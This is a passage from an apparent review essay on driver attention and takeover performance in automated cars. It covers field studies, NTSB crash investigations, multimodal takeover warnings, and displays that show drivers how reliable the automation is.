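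How much drivers attended to the road depended substantially on whether the car helped with speed or steering, although the usual classifications count the two as the same level of automation. Carsten and colleagues cite earlier work in which drivers found adaptive cruise control no less work than driving by hand, while automatic steering did reduce their workload. Steering requires constant small corrections, and perhaps drivers are free to do something else only when the car makes those corrections for them.

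The fixed order weakens the study as evidence about automation alone. Drivers met the highest level of automation on their third trip along the same dull road, when they might have been tempted to watch a DVD even without automation. Carsten and colleagues chose that order to see how experience carried over. Llaneras and colleagues (2013) saw a similar shift on a test track, where drivers took longer looks away from the road and did more side tasks when a prototype both steered and kept its distance from the car ahead than when it only kept its distance.

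Drivers also choose when to do side tasks. Wandtner's participants did the side task mostly while the car was driving, and avoided starting it shortly before a takeover they could see coming. When the takeover request came, they were much more willing to drop a task that used their eyes and hands than one that only needed listening and speaking, which suggests that people have some sense of which tasks are dangerous.

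But drivers can only regulate themselves this way if they have some idea of when they will need to take over. Wandtner's drivers had a conditional system that told them when to do so, and some of those moments were predictable. A supervised car can't warn its driver about an obstacle it doesn't recognise. Anna can put her phone away before roadworks she knows about, but she can't anticipate the strip of tyre in her lane.

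### What drivers do on real roads

The effects of familiarity take weeks to appear, so IIHS and researchers at MIT lent cars to 20 volunteers in Massachusetts for a month. Ten drove a 2017 Volvo S90, whose Level 2 system could steer and keep its distance from the car ahead, and ten drove a 2016 Range Rover Evoque with adaptive cruise control only. Reagan and colleagues reported in 2021 that, by the end of the month, drivers using the Volvo's system were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. They were also about 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they drove manually.

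The second figure is less alarming than it sounds. People hardly ever let go of the wheel in a car that doesn't steer itself, because it's dangerous, so almost any amount under automation would be a large multiple. The growth over the month is more worrying, because it suggests that people are more careful in half-hour experiments than they would be after longer use. With ten people per car, though, a few unusually relaxed drivers could have shifted the average a lot.

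Morando and colleagues (2021) studied owners of the Tesla Model S and Model X in their daily driving. They compared where drivers looked before and after switching Autopilot off on motorways, on 290 occasions. With Autopilot on, drivers looked less at the road and more at things unrelated to driving than after they switched it off, and they looked away for longer at a time. They didn't make up for this with longer looks ahead.

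Comparing the same person a few moments apart on the same road rules out many other explanations, but not the most obvious one, which is that people take over when something needs their attention, such as an exit or a slow lorry. They would then look at the road more after the switch even if automation had no effect on attention. The comparison therefore probably exaggerates how inattentive automation makes people, though it is good evidence that owners take long looks away while the car is driving.

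Regular users say much the same about themselves. In the IIHS survey of owners described earlier, 53% of Super Cruise (Cadillac) users, 42% of Autopilot (Tesla) users and 12% of ProPILOT Assist (Nissan) users said they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. All three were Level 2 systems, but the gap between them is so large that "supervised automation" may be too broad a category for predicting how people behave. Super Cruise let drivers take their hands off the wheel, for example, while ProPILOT Assist required hands on it, and Cadillac buyers may differ from Nissan buyers.

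After long use, drivers can make an even more basic error and assume the system is on when it is off. Kyle Shanahan, an American football coach, had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving for years before he crashed into oncoming traffic in 2026. According to Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer*, he had bent down to pick up his phone, believing the system was on when it was off. His inattention would have been risky even with the system on. The crash would not count as a failure of automation in most statistics, but a habit formed under automation seems to have contributed to it.

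### Williston, Mountain View and Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but doesn't regulate cars, examined three fatal crashes that shaped this debate. The crashes are useful partly because the evidence about what the driver was paying attention to differed greatly between them.

In May 2016, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot ran under a lorry turning across a highway near Williston, Florida. Neither the car nor its driver braked, although the lorry had been in view for several seconds. Autopilot had been on for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB blamed the lorry driver's failure to give way and the car driver's inattention, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It also criticised Autopilot's design for letting him disengage for so long.

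The investigators established that the driver had not responded and had mostly not held the wheel. They couldn't tell where he was looking, because a steering sensor doesn't track gaze and nobody had a recording of his eyes. He may have been looking at something else, or daydreaming. Given the Swedish experiment, he could also have seen the lorry and waited for the car to brake.

In March 2018, a 2017 Tesla Model X on Autopilot steered out of its lane in Mountain View, California, into the wedge of road between the motorway and an exit. It sped up and hit the end of a concrete barrier. The car detected no hands on the wheel in the last six seconds before the crash, and the driver neither braked nor steered. Phone records showed that a game was active during the drive. The NTSB concluded that the driver did not respond because he was distracted, probably by the game, and relied too much on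 Autopilot.

This driver had told his family that the car had veered towards the same barrier on earlier trips. Simple overtrust doesn't explain the crash well, because he seems to have known about this exact problem and still not acted on it when he needed to. Drivers can't make much use of knowing where a car fails if they aren't keeping track of their location.

The **Tempe** crash, in Arizona five days earlier, involved a 2017 Volvo XC90 that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle. It struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road at night. A paid operator sat at the wheel to supervise, and in this case investigators had video of the operator's face. The operator had looked down towards her phone for about a third of the trip, and looked up again only about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably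 have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

Of the three cases, Tempe gives the clearest proof of visual distraction. It also shows that making supervision someone's job does not solve the problem, since the operator was trained and paid to do it and had no destination of her own to reach. The NTSB partly blamed Uber for failing to guard against complacency among its operators. Few people do that job, but owners of supervised cars have the same duty with less preparation.

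Pipkorn and colleagues note that such crash investigations have found long periods of hands-off driving. The investigations can't show how common inattention is, because they cover only trips that ended in a crash, and thousands of other drivers may have played the same game on the same road and arrived safely.

### Distracted compared with whom?

A defender of supervised automation could object that all this compares real drivers of automated cars with unrealistically attentive drivers of ordinary ones. People also text, eat and daydream while driving cars with no automation. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* attributes almost a third of fatal road accidents to inattention. Dingus and colleagues (2016) analysed video from more than 3,500 American drivers and found them doing something distracting about half of the time. If drivers are this distracted anyway, a car that keeps its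 lane while its driver reads a message may be an improvement.

The objection is valid against studies without a manual comparison. All 76 people in the Swedish experiment were using automation when the obstacle appeared, so nobody knows how many would have hit it while driving manually. The objection is weaker against Biondi and colleagues, Lee and colleagues or the IIHS field trial, which compared the same people driving with and without automation. People in those studies generally paid more attention when driving manually.

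Less attention doesn't necessarily mean more crashes, because the car handles most events by itself. A crash under supervised automation usually happens only when the car fails to handle an event and the driver doesn't step in. Suppose a person driving by hand mishandles one event in 1,000, distractions included. Dividing that rate by the failure rate of the invented car from earlier gives the share of the car's failures that its driver could miss before the two together did worse than the person alone.

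| Condition | Car fails | Share of failures the driver can afford to miss |
|---|---:|---:|
| Clear motorway | 0.1% | 100% |
| Heavy rain | 3% | 3.3% |
| Roadworks | 20% | 0.5% |

On the clear motorway, the driver could miss every failure and still be no worse off than when driving by hand. In roadworks, they could miss only one in 200. If people driving by hand are twice as bad as assumed, the share of failures the driver could miss doubles, but only to 6.7% in rain and 1% in roadworks. In the Swedish experiment, 28% of drivers missed the failure. At that rate, the car would have to handle all but about one event in 280 to do as well as a person driving by hand.

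So the objection is probably right about easy roads and wrong about hard ones, and the fact that manual drivers also get distracted does little to change this. The calculation also favors the automation by assuming that it never creates danger. In the Mountain View crash, the driver's lane was clear, and the car created the danger by steering out of it. A distracted person driving by hand might have drifted into the same barrier, but many distracted people pass it every day in cars they steer themselves.

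## Do warnings through several senses bring drivers back in time?

Warnings through several senses bring most drivers back to the wheel in time. People who are reading or playing a game usually have their hands on the wheel within about two seconds of a sound or vibration, and adding a warning through another sense saves at most a few tenths of a second. Working out what the traffic is doing is harder and takes longer, and a stronger alarm does little to speed it up.

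### From the alarm to the steering wheel

When Anna's car warns her to take over before the roadworks, she has to notice the signal, put aside her e-mail, look up, work out what is happening, choose what to do and act. In *What determines the take-over time?*, Zeeb, Buchner and Schrauf (2015) proposed that some of these steps overlap. A driver can reach for the wheel while looking up, but has to see the traffic before they can start to understand it. In the experiments they cite, drivers typically looked at the road in under a second and touched the wheel after 1.5 to 1.8 seconds. At 120 km/h, a car travels 50 to 60 metres before the driver touches the wheel.

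They tested the idea with 89 people in a moving simulator. The car followed an SUV at 120 km/h while the participants texted or searched the web on the car's built-in screen. After two easy takeovers, the SUV swerved around a broken-down vehicle at the last moment. Other cars filled the left lane, so only braking could prevent a crash. The automation sounded an alarm and began to brake, which left 4.9 to 6.6 seconds before impact.

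The researchers then grouped the drivers by where they had looked during the previous minute. The 20 least watchful had gone 44 seconds on average without looking at the road, and the 33 most watchful about 9 seconds. The groups touched the wheel equally fast, but the least watchful began to brake after 2.3 seconds and the most watchful after 1.6. Of the least watchful drivers, 45% crashed, compared with 15% of the most watchful. Only two drivers in the experiment hit the broken-down vehicle. The others who crashed hit a car in the left lane, so they had evidently reacted to the alarm by steering into a full lane.

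The scenario was deliberately harsh, and people who keep glancing at the road may be more careful drivers in other ways. Still, the result fits the idea that moving the hands is almost a reflex, while understanding the situation depends on what the driver already knew about the traffic.

The table shows how far a car travels during three lead times, at the top speeds of the Level 3 systems that BMW and Mercedes sold and at two motorway speeds.

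| Speed | 3 seconds | 7 seconds | 10 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 60 km/h (BMW) | 50 m | 117 m | 167 m |
| 95 km/h (Mercedes) | 79 m | 185 m | 264 m |
| 120 km/h | 100 m | 233 m | 333 m |
| 130 km/h | 108 m | 253 m | 361 m |

Researchers often give drivers seven seconds to take over. Under UN Regulation 157, the international rule for approving Level 3 lane-keeping systems, a car whose driver doesn't respond must wait at least 10 seconds after the request before it starts bringing itself to a stop, unless something has seriously failed. At 130 km/h, the car travels more than 350 metres in 10 seconds, so it must either recognise a limit of its abilities from that far away or cope by itself with whatever it meets in the meantime.

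### What makes a takeover slow or clumsy

The broadest evidence on takeover speed is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 experiments. On average, drivers took over faster when the request used sound or vibration instead of sight alone. They were also faster when the situation was urgent, when they were not holding a device or doing a visual task, and when they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. Age had no consistent effect.

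The finding about urgency makes takeover times harder to interpret, because a slow takeover may mean that the driver couldn't act sooner or that they saw no need to. Drivers tend to take longer when they have more time. In a second experiment by Zeeb and colleagues, published in 2016, 37% of drivers let the whole four-second lead time run out before they intervened, and none of them crashed.

The finding about practice suggests that drivers on the road will take over more slowly than in published studies. A study participant may get several takeover requests within an hour, whereas the owner of a Level 3 car might go weeks without one and then get one while watching a film.

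Martens and Zhang (2020), who also worked on the meta-analysis, point out in their presentation *Transition from automated to manual driving* that it used mean takeover times, while collisions involve the outliers. Factors that raise the mean also tend to widen the spread. Suppose that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, and that the standard deviation is 40% of the mean. With a mean of 2.5 seconds, about 0.2% of drivers would be dangerously late, needing more than seven seconds. With a mean of 3.5 seconds, about 2.3% would, which is eleven times as many.

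Traffic can easily add that second. In one simulator experiment, 72 people rode in an automated car at 120 km/h until a double beep sounded and a stopped car appeared 233 metres ahead, seven seconds away. The researchers varied how many vehicles were in the neighbouring lanes. In the table, takeover time is the time until the driver clearly steered or braked. Time to collision is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle at its current speed. The table shows the average of the lowest values drivers reached.

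| Vehicles per kilometre | Takeover time | Lowest time to collision |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 2.57 s | 2.77 s |
| 10 | 3.42 s | 1.72 s |
| 20 | 3.51 s | 1.59 s |

Drivers put their hands on the wheel equally fast in all three conditions, so traffic evidently slowed their decisions rather than their movements. With other vehicles around, more than one in ten takeovers ended in a crash.

Half of the participants were also playing a guessing game aloud with the experimenter, a task similar to a hands-free phone call. The game had no significant effect on takeover time and at most a small one on safety margins. *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Radlmayr, 2020), a dissertation based on four experiments, likewise found that the traffic situation strongly affected takeovers, while side tasks and long periods of automated driving did not.

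That doesn't make side tasks harmless. In the 72-driver experiment, the stopped car appeared only when the beep sounded, so a driver who had been watching the road could not have seen it earlier. On a real motorway, an attentive driver might have noticed brake lights half a kilometre ahead.

Side tasks can also make a takeover worse without delaying it. In a 2016 experiment, Zeeb and colleagues gave 79 people an e-mail to answer, a news article to read, a video to watch or nothing to do. In one takeover, a side wind hit the car in a bend. All the groups touched the wheel equally fast, but people who had been reading or watching strayed 28 or 29 centimetres from the middle of the lane on average, compared with 20 for those with no task. Participants rated e-mail the most distracting task and video the least, but the e-mail writers did not do significantly worse than the people with no task.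 The group with no task had only 11 people, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect, but people also seem to be poor judges of which tasks leave them unready to take over.

All of these tasks were on a fixed screen, so drivers didn't have to put anything down. That may be why the tasks delayed them so little, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that handheld devices slow people down.

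Most of this evidence comes from simulators, and Pipkorn, Tivesten and colleagues (2023) note the same about handover research in general in *Driver Response to Take-Over Requests in Real Traffic*. *Evaluation of Imminent Take-Over Requests With Real Automation on a Test Track* (Wintersberger, Schartmüller and colleagues, 2021) is one of the studies that tested urgent requests outside the simulator. Real danger could make drivers react faster or watch the road more beforehand, and in either case simulators would overestimate reaction times.

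### Why several senses should help, and by how much

A driver who is reading may not see a light on the dashboard, but can still hear a tone or feel the seat shake. Multiple-resource theory predicts this, because neither signal requires the driver to look away from the reading. A second signal also helps when something masks the first. In the 72-driver experiment, a 79-year-old missed the double beep, perhaps because the experimenter was talking, but might have noticed a vibrating seat.

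Suppose a distracted driver misses a visual signal 40% of the time, a sound 10% and a vibration 15%. If the misses were independent, the driver would miss all three 0.6% of the time (0.4 × 0.1 × 0.15), or about one request in 167.

One cause can block several senses at once, so real misses are not independent. A driver who has dozed off can't see the light and is also harder to reach by sound or touch. Suppose the driver is dozing during 5% of requests, and then misses the light 90% of the time and the sound and the vibration 80% of the time each. If the driver misses slightly fewer signals than before when awake, the overall miss rates are still 40% for the light, 10% for the sound and 15% for the vibration. But the driver now misses all three signals in 3.1% of requests, or one in 32. More than nine-tenths of those complete misses happen while the driver is dozing, so preventing dozing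 would help more than adding a fourth signal.

Some people do seem to miss more warnings than others. In *Your Interface, Your Control*, Gomaa, Engel and colleagues (2025) had 29 people type city names or search for shapes on a tablet in a simulated car. A visual warning appeared seven seconds before a collision, either straight ahead or on a second tablet beside the wheel. The participants missed 18 of roughly 230 warnings. The researchers divided the participants by gaze pattern into two groups of almost equal size. The group that looked at the road for longer at a time missed four warnings. The other group missed 14, 12 of them on the tablet beside the wheel.

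Gomaa and colleagues want cars to adapt their requests to the driver and the surroundings, which seems sensible given such differences. But their advice to use shorter lead times and the lower display for hazards in simple surroundings is harder to accept. Drivers missed more requests in the simple surroundings than in the complex ones, and most of the less watchful group's misses were on the lower display. The advice about lead time also hasn't been tested directly. A companion experiment with 37 people compared lead times of 4, 8 and 12 seconds, but none of its takeovers involved a hazard.

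### What happens when researchers combine the signals

*Effects of User Interfaces on Take-Over Performance* (Kim, van Egmond and Happee, 2021) reviewed 25 simulator studies of the displays and alarms used in takeovers. Two of them compared every combination of sight, sound and vibration. Politis and colleagues (2015) measured how quickly 21 people playing a tablet game pressed a button to take over. Yoon and colleagues (2019) measured how quickly 20 people watching a video got their hands to the wheel, and the table shows those times.

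| Signal | Politis: button press | Yoon: hands on wheel |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sight | 6.91 s | 1.84 s |
| Sound | 2.24 s | 1.61 s |
| Vibration | 2.85 s | 1.64 s |
| Sight and sound | 2.12 s | 1.30 s |
| Sight and vibration | 2.37 s | 1.54 s |
| Sound and vibration | 2.32 s | 1.30 s |
| All three | 2.21 s | 1.26 s |

A visual-only takeover request is clearly a bad idea. In the tablet game, it delayed drivers by more than four seconds, in which a car at 120 km/h travels over 130 metres. The evidence for adding other signals to a good sound is much weaker. In the first experiment, drivers responded 0.03 seconds faster to all three signals together than to sound alone. In the second, they responded 0.35 seconds faster, but the difference was not statistically significant.

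Petermeijer and colleagues (2017) tested single signals on a larger group, 101 people. Drivers began to steer or brake after 1.54 seconds with a sound, 1.47 with a vibration and 2.29 with a visual signal. The sense used mattered less later in the takeover, which is consistent with a signal mainly affecting how soon the driver looks up.

Extra signals can slow drivers' responses. In two of the studies that Kim and colleagues reviewed, drivers took longer when a visual signal accompanied the sound. In one of them, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.6 seconds. Drivers may have stopped to look at the display, which wastes time in an emergency but could help if the display shows something useful.

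The benefit of a second sense is clearer when sound is unavailable. *Multimodal Takeover Requests for Drivers with Hearing Loss* (Chu, Lo and Huang, 2026) tested 40 people aged 18 to 44, none of whom reported hearing loss. Half wore earplugs under headphones that played white noise. The car requested takeovers before roadworks with an icon, vibrations in the seat, or both. Participants first moved a control after 1.61 seconds with the icon, 1.65 with the vibration and 1.38 with both. They began to steer around the roadworks about 0.4 seconds sooner with both than with either alone.

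The earplugs made no significant difference, but none of the takeover requests used sound, so there was little for the participants to miss. People who have been deaf for years may also scan the road differently from students who have just put in earplugs. The experiment is therefore better evidence that visual and vibration warnings work well together than that they work as well for deaf drivers as for hearing ones. Some participants could barely feel the vibration while others found it strong, which is a problem for any car that relies on vibration.

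Smell seems too slow for an alarm, but it may make drivers more alert. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Olfactory Facilitation of Takeover Performance in Highly Automated Driving*, let 60 people fall into a light sleep and then woke them with a request to avoid a stalled vehicle. Half got a puff of peppermint with the request and half got plain air. The peppermint didn't speed up drivers' reactions, but those who got it seemed more alert afterwards and handled the takeover better. Sound woke drivers faster than vibration. Level 3 rules don't allow drivers to sleep, but some will nod off anyway. A scent released a minute before expected roadworks might help them more than one released with the alarm, though the study did not test this.

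### A fast reaction can be a bad one

Reacting a few tenths of a second sooner makes little difference when the lead time is long. A car at 120 km/h that brakes hard on a dry road, at 8 metres per second squared, needs about 69 metres to stop. With a lead time of seven seconds, or 233 metres, the driver can start braking as late as 4.9 seconds after the request and still stop in time. Someone who would have braked after two seconds gains little from braking after 1.8, and could use some of the remaining time to check the mirrors. With a lead time of three seconds, the driver has to brake within 0.9 seconds, which hardly anyone manages after looking up from a phone. After that, the driver can avoid a collision only by steering, with almost no time to see whether the next lane is free.

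The alarm that drivers react to fastest may also make them react most roughly. Chu and colleagues compared a plain alert with messages that showed where another car was approaching and messages that told drivers which way to go. When both used sight and vibration, the plain alert got a faster first reaction than the message about the other car. But it also led to a peak acceleration of 9.1 metres per second squared, close to the limit of what ordinary tyres can grip, compared with 7.6 for the message. Drivers were slowest to start steering, at 2.9 seconds, when vibration alone told them which way to go, presumably because they had to decode a pattern on their backs.

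Politis and colleagues varied the urgency of spoken words and vibrations. According to Kim and colleagues' review, this shortened takeover times, but drivers sometimes failed to take control at all and wandered more in the lane afterwards. In another study in the review, urgent wording helped when drivers had seven seconds but made no difference when they had three and could already see the danger.

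A warning can also tell the driver where to look. In *Guiding drivers' attention to the right place at the right time*, Arabian, Goodridge and colleagues tested spoken warnings on 48 people in a simulator at the University of Leeds. The car drove at 60 mph under supervised automation until the screens went blank for about four seconds. Before the view returned, a voice in the driver's headphones said "left", "right" or "look". The driver then saw a stationary vehicle three seconds ahead and a lorry overtaking on one side. "Left" or "right" gave the direction of the free lane in some drives and the direction of the lorry in others.

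Drivers first looked at the mirror for the free lane after 0.60 seconds when the voice named that lane, compared with 0.73 seconds when it only said "look". The warning worked better when it was given up to 0.6 seconds before the view returned. Arabian and colleagues relate this to a known effect in which people who see and hear something at the same moment tend to notice only what they see. If so, drivers may miss part of the sound when a car triggers every signal at once.

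But drivers also checked their mirrors less when the voice named the free lane. They looked at the mirror on the lorry's side in 4% of trials, compared with 25% when the voice only said "look". They also looked less often at the mirror for the free lane, even though they were about to move into it. This saves time if the warning is right, as it always was in this experiment. If a car's sensors missed a motorcyclist, however, the driver could move into an occupied lane without looking. Arabian and colleagues suggest that drivers may have trusted the warnings more when they named a lane. If so, helpful warnings may encourage overtrust.

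The benefit is also less certain than this one experiment suggests. In an earlier test by de Winter and colleagues (2022), people watched animated motorway scenes and pressed a key to choose a direction. Directional sounds had no significant effect on where they looked, because they relied on what they could see. The Leeds participants had a steering wheel and practised 24 takeovers in each drive, so they had time to learn what the words meant. Anna might first hear such a warning in a real emergency.

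Displays that explain the scene seem to help drivers after their first reaction. Kim and colleagues reviewed four studies of augmented reality, which here means graphics on the windscreen that appear to lie on the road. None found that drivers intervened sooner, but in all four they drove better afterwards. The choice of graphic also affected how drivers responded. In one study, a red marking on the danger led a quarter of drivers to brake and stay in their lane, while a green path around it led every driver to follow it.

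Radlmayr's fourth experiment suggests that customer feedback can mislead designers. He showed drivers why they had to take over on a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road. They took over no better than with an ordinary display, but felt significantly safer and more satisfied.

### False alarms and silent failures

Most experiments use only genuine takeover requests. Every request in the experiment by Chu and colleagues was valid, and they note that real systems will also produce false alarms and miss some dangers. Parasuraman and Riley's argument about false alarms applies here too, since a driver who has repeatedly interrupted a film for false alarms has reason to delay responding to the next request.

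Using several senses makes each false alarm more unpleasant, because a driver can ignore a needless chime more easily than a chime, a flashing light and a shaking seat. It doesn't make false alarms more frequent, since the car makes one decision and then triggers all the signals together. Chu and colleagues cite evidence that drivers may switch off sounds that annoy them, and a driver who can't switch off the takeover request can still stop using the automation.

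One compromise is to start gently and add stronger signals if the driver doesn't respond. The paper on the 72-driver experiment suggested such a sequence after one participant missed the beep. It suits a lead time of 10 seconds, because at 120 km/h three seconds of gentle chiming use up only 100 of the 333 metres available. With a lead time of three seconds, the car should use its strongest signals at once because there is no time for a gentle start.

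Even good warning signals help only if the car detects that it is about to fail. Suppose that a Level 3 car detects 95% of the situations it can't handle early enough to warn the driver. With the miss rates from the example of the dozing driver, sound alone would alert the driver in 85.5% of those situations and all three signals in 92%. Now suppose that a supervised car detects only half of them. Sound alone would alert the driver in 45% and all three signals in 48%. The extra signals help the second driver much less because in most of the failures that surprise that driver, the car gives no signal.

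Good warnings may even make those silent failures more dangerous, because a driver who has learned to rely on the alarm has less reason to look up when no alarm sounds. In the experiment by Petersen and colleagues, drivers who were used to a spoken instruction seemed to wait for it before taking over.

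## Can the car show the driver how far to trust it?

A car can show its driver how well its automation is working. In simulators, drivers with such a display watched the road more when the car was close to its limits, and took over more safely. But the displays in the most detailed of these experiments never gave a wrong signal. On a real road, a display would often give false alarms, and it would miss errors that the car had not detected.

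### A car that corrects its driver

The most ambitious version of the idea is Wintersberger and Riener's proposal, mentioned earlier, that a car should measure and correct its driver's trust. In their model, the car keeps comparing the driver's trust in a function, such as automated steering, with how trustworthy that function is in the current conditions. The driver gets the least feedback when the two match, and more the further trust falls below or rises above trustworthiness, so a graph of feedback against trust is U-shaped.

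The more critical the function, the smaller the mismatch the car tolerates. At the highest criticality, 1, it tolerates none. Automated motorway driving would be near 1. A navigation system would be much lower, because a wrong turn usually delays the driver by only a few minutes.

Suppose that the car of Ben, the driver who trusts his car equally everywhere, could score his trust in each function and the function's trustworthiness from 0 to 100. It sends him a message when the mismatch is more than 5 points for steering or 25 for navigation. In roadworks, both functions have a trustworthiness of 80 and Ben trusts both at 99, so the mismatch of 19 points triggers a message about steering only. After the roadworks, the steering's trustworthiness rises to 99.9 and the messages stop, although Ben's trust hasn't changed.

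To do this, the car would need five things:

| What the car needs | Where the model would get it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The driver's current trust in each function | Gaze, side tasks, and where the driver uses the function | All of these depend on other things besides trust |
| The function's current trustworthiness | Sensors, maps, weather, traffic, accident and test statistics | Statistics describe kinds of road, and sensors miss some of their own errors |
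| One scale for both | The model assumes it | Trust has no unit |
| The function's criticality | The same data as for trustworthiness | Somebody must decide how much error is acceptable |
| Messages that shift trust by the right amount | The driver's reactions to earlier messages | The car may have few occasions to learn from |

A carmaker could choose the criticality itself and roughly estimate trustworthiness from test records and the weather. The driver's trust is the hardest of the three to estimate, because gaze is a poor measure of how much any one person trusts the car. Wintersberger and Riener also suggest checking whether drivers use a function where its designers intended. Someone who switches on a motorway system on a country road might overtrust it, and someone who never uses it might distrust it. But the first driver may just be tired, and a car that can detect that it is on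 a country road could refuse to switch the system on.

The messages could be explanations, retraining or information about the car's uncertainty. The model also allows for a deliberate drop in performance, in which the car briefly drives as if it did not have the situation fully under control. This might well make drivers look up. But a driver who finds out that the car sometimes fakes difficulty has a reason to ignore signs of real difficulty, and the worse driving would also affect drivers in the next lane. Wintersberger and Riener did not test the model in that paper, whose two experiments were about passengers' reactions to an automated driver and about moral dilemmas.

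A reliability display is a simpler version of the same idea. It gives every driver the same continuous signal of how well the automation is performing, or how uncertain it is, and leaves them to adjust their own trust. The car doesn't have to measure the driver's trust, but it still has to estimate its own reliability.

### A face, seven bars and a heartbeat

Two 2013 studies of displays of the car's uncertainty seem to have found opposite effects on trust. In *Improving the Driver-Automation Interaction*, Beller, Heesen and Vollrath showed drivers a schematic uncertain face in the instrument cluster when the situation was unclear. Helldin and colleagues used seven bars, each standing for one level of uncertainty. According to *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations* (2026), the face raised trust and the bars lowered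 it.

Both displays nonetheless made driving safer. Drivers who saw the face kept a longer time to collision, and drivers who saw the bars took over faster than drivers without them. Judging the bars by the trust questionnaire alone would have missed this benefit.

Drivers with the bars also spent longer looking away from the road and doing other things, even though they trusted the car less. They may have started to rely on the bars, which would explain this: a driver who expects a warning before trouble can read in the meantime, whatever they think of the car. This is efficient under conditional automation, but under supervised automation it means the driver is relying on the display instead of supervising the car.

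A display that makes trust change with the car's ability is more useful than one that only raises or lowers trust. *Automation Transparency* (Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, 2019) tested this with 34 people in a simulated Level 3 car. The car drove along a British motorway at 70 mph for 20 minutes while participants searched for targets on a tablet. The simulation used fog because it scatters the pulses that some car sensors rely on, and visibility fell in steps from about 1,000 metres to 90. The control group had no display. The other group saw an animated heart in the instrument cluster, which beat 50 times a minute in clear air and 140 times in the thickest fog. The screen also flashed red for half a second whenever the rate rose.

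Trust ratings rose and fell with visibility only among people who had the heartbeat. When thick fog followed the last clear stretch, they also shifted about 22 percentage points of their looking time from the tablet to the road. The control group faced the same fog but hardly changed where they looked. The car then asked everyone to take over when it was seven seconds from a stopped vehicle. The heartbeat group's minimum time to collision averaged 2.77 seconds, compared with 1.64 seconds for the control group, and they swerved less sharply. At a steady 70 mph, the difference of 1.1 seconds would be about 35 metres.

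The ratings alone would be weak evidence, because participants had just seen a display that largely gave them the answer. The gaze and takeover results are stronger evidence. But the heartbeat group may mainly have learned that fog is a problem for the car, which the control group could have been told in one sentence beforehand. In the experiment by Kraus and colleagues, telling participants in advance about one weakness of the sensors seemed to have a similar benefit without any display.

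The heartbeat also had drawbacks. People who had it spent 12% of their time looking at it before the takeover request, reported more effort, and completed fewer searches even in clear air. They disliked having to keep checking for changes. Kunze and colleagues doubt that owners would make that effort for long if the car was driving safely, and they cite a longer simulator study in which drivers began to miss changes on such a display.

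Recent studies have therefore used more than one session. Jansen, Colley and colleagues (2025) had 50 people watch films of real drives every morning and evening for three days, with graphics showing the car's uncertainty about pedestrians and other vehicles. The 2026 study of optimised displays also ran for three days, with 74 people. Repeated sessions are an improvement, but three days is short compared with the months an owner may wait for a serious failure. People watching films also can't take over from the car, so their ratings of trust and safety don't show how they would drive.

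### Light, vibration and smell

Drivers have to look at the heartbeat, but they can notice other signals without looking. Kunze (2019), in *Enhancing User Experience and Safety in the Context of Automated Driving*, developed one that uses light and vibration. He first had 25 people rate eight vibration patterns in a car seat. The word "uncertainty" had confused people in pilot tests, so he asked whether each pattern showed that the car was "struggling" more or less than before. The clearest pattern, a vibration of growing strength, scored 5.7 out of 7 for "more" and 2.2 for "less". None of the eight conveyed an improvement better than a deterioration. Seat vibration can apparently show only that the car is doing worse, so another signal has to show when it has recovered.

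In the finished design, that signal was a strip of light on top of the centre console. It stayed dark while the car was performing well. As uncertainty rose, it lit up, grew and finally pulsed, and the seat vibrated to signal the increase. Each of 24 new participants made one drive with this display and one with the heartbeat display. The table compares the two experiments. A higher time to collision and a lower sideways acceleration are better.

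| | First experiment: no display | First experiment: heartbeat | Second experiment: heartbeat | Second experiment: light and vibration |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Lowest time to collision | 1.64 s | 2.77 s | 2.50 s | 3.50 s |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.36 s | 2.09 s | 1.99 s | 1.25 s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 2.45 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² | 1.54 m/s² | 1.66 m/s² |

The differences in reaction time could be due to chance in both experiments. The gain in time to collision is better supported, and the gaze records suggest it came from participants watching the road more. When uncertainty was highest, participants with the light and vibration spent 1% of their time looking at the light and 45% looking at the road, compared with 8% on the display and 32% on the road with the heartbeat. They also rated the light and vibration much less mentally demanding (3.1 against 5.3 out of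 7), and 20 of the 24 preferred it. Trust fell by about 19 points out of 100 for each step up in uncertainty, whichever display they had.

Part of this advantage may come from the light's position. The tablet with the search task was fixed to the centre console, directly below the strip, while the heartbeat was behind the steering wheel. A driver holding a phone in their lap might notice the strip less easily, though they would still feel the seat.

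A single light or heartbeat also can't show which function is in doubt. Anna would like to know whether the uncertainty is about the lane or the distance to the lorry ahead, because she would watch for different things. Kunze tried showing uncertainty for separate functions and warned that the extra detail can increase the driver's workload. A display that helps drivers judge which functions to trust may therefore reduce the attention to the road that it was meant to restore.

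Wintersberger, Dmitrenko and colleagues (2019), in *S(C)ENTINEL*, tried smell instead. Their reason was much the same as Kunze's: a visual display gives more visual work to a driver who may already be busy with a side task, whereas nobody has to look at a scent. They put 25 drivers in a high-fidelity simulator and compared three conditions:

- no reliability display
- a visual reliability display
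- the visual display with scents added.

They measured participants' task performance, surveyed their trust in the technology and acceptance of it, and interviewed them. From these results, they concluded that smells "could become a valuable extension" for calibrating trust.

That conclusion is cautious, and the design would not support a stronger one. The scents always accompanied the visual display, so any benefit might come from having a second signal, and a vibrating seat might have worked as well. With only 25 people, the study also had little power to distinguish a small benefit from chance.

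Three of the same researchers, Dmitrenko, Maggioni and Obrist (2018), had earlier used scents for specific messages. In *I smell trouble*, they taught drivers to associate lavender, peppermint and lemon with "slow down", "short inter-vehicle distance" and "lane departure". Participants found the scents less distracting and more helpful than visual notifications, and made fewer driving mistakes with them. So people can learn what a few scents mean, at least for the length of an experiment.

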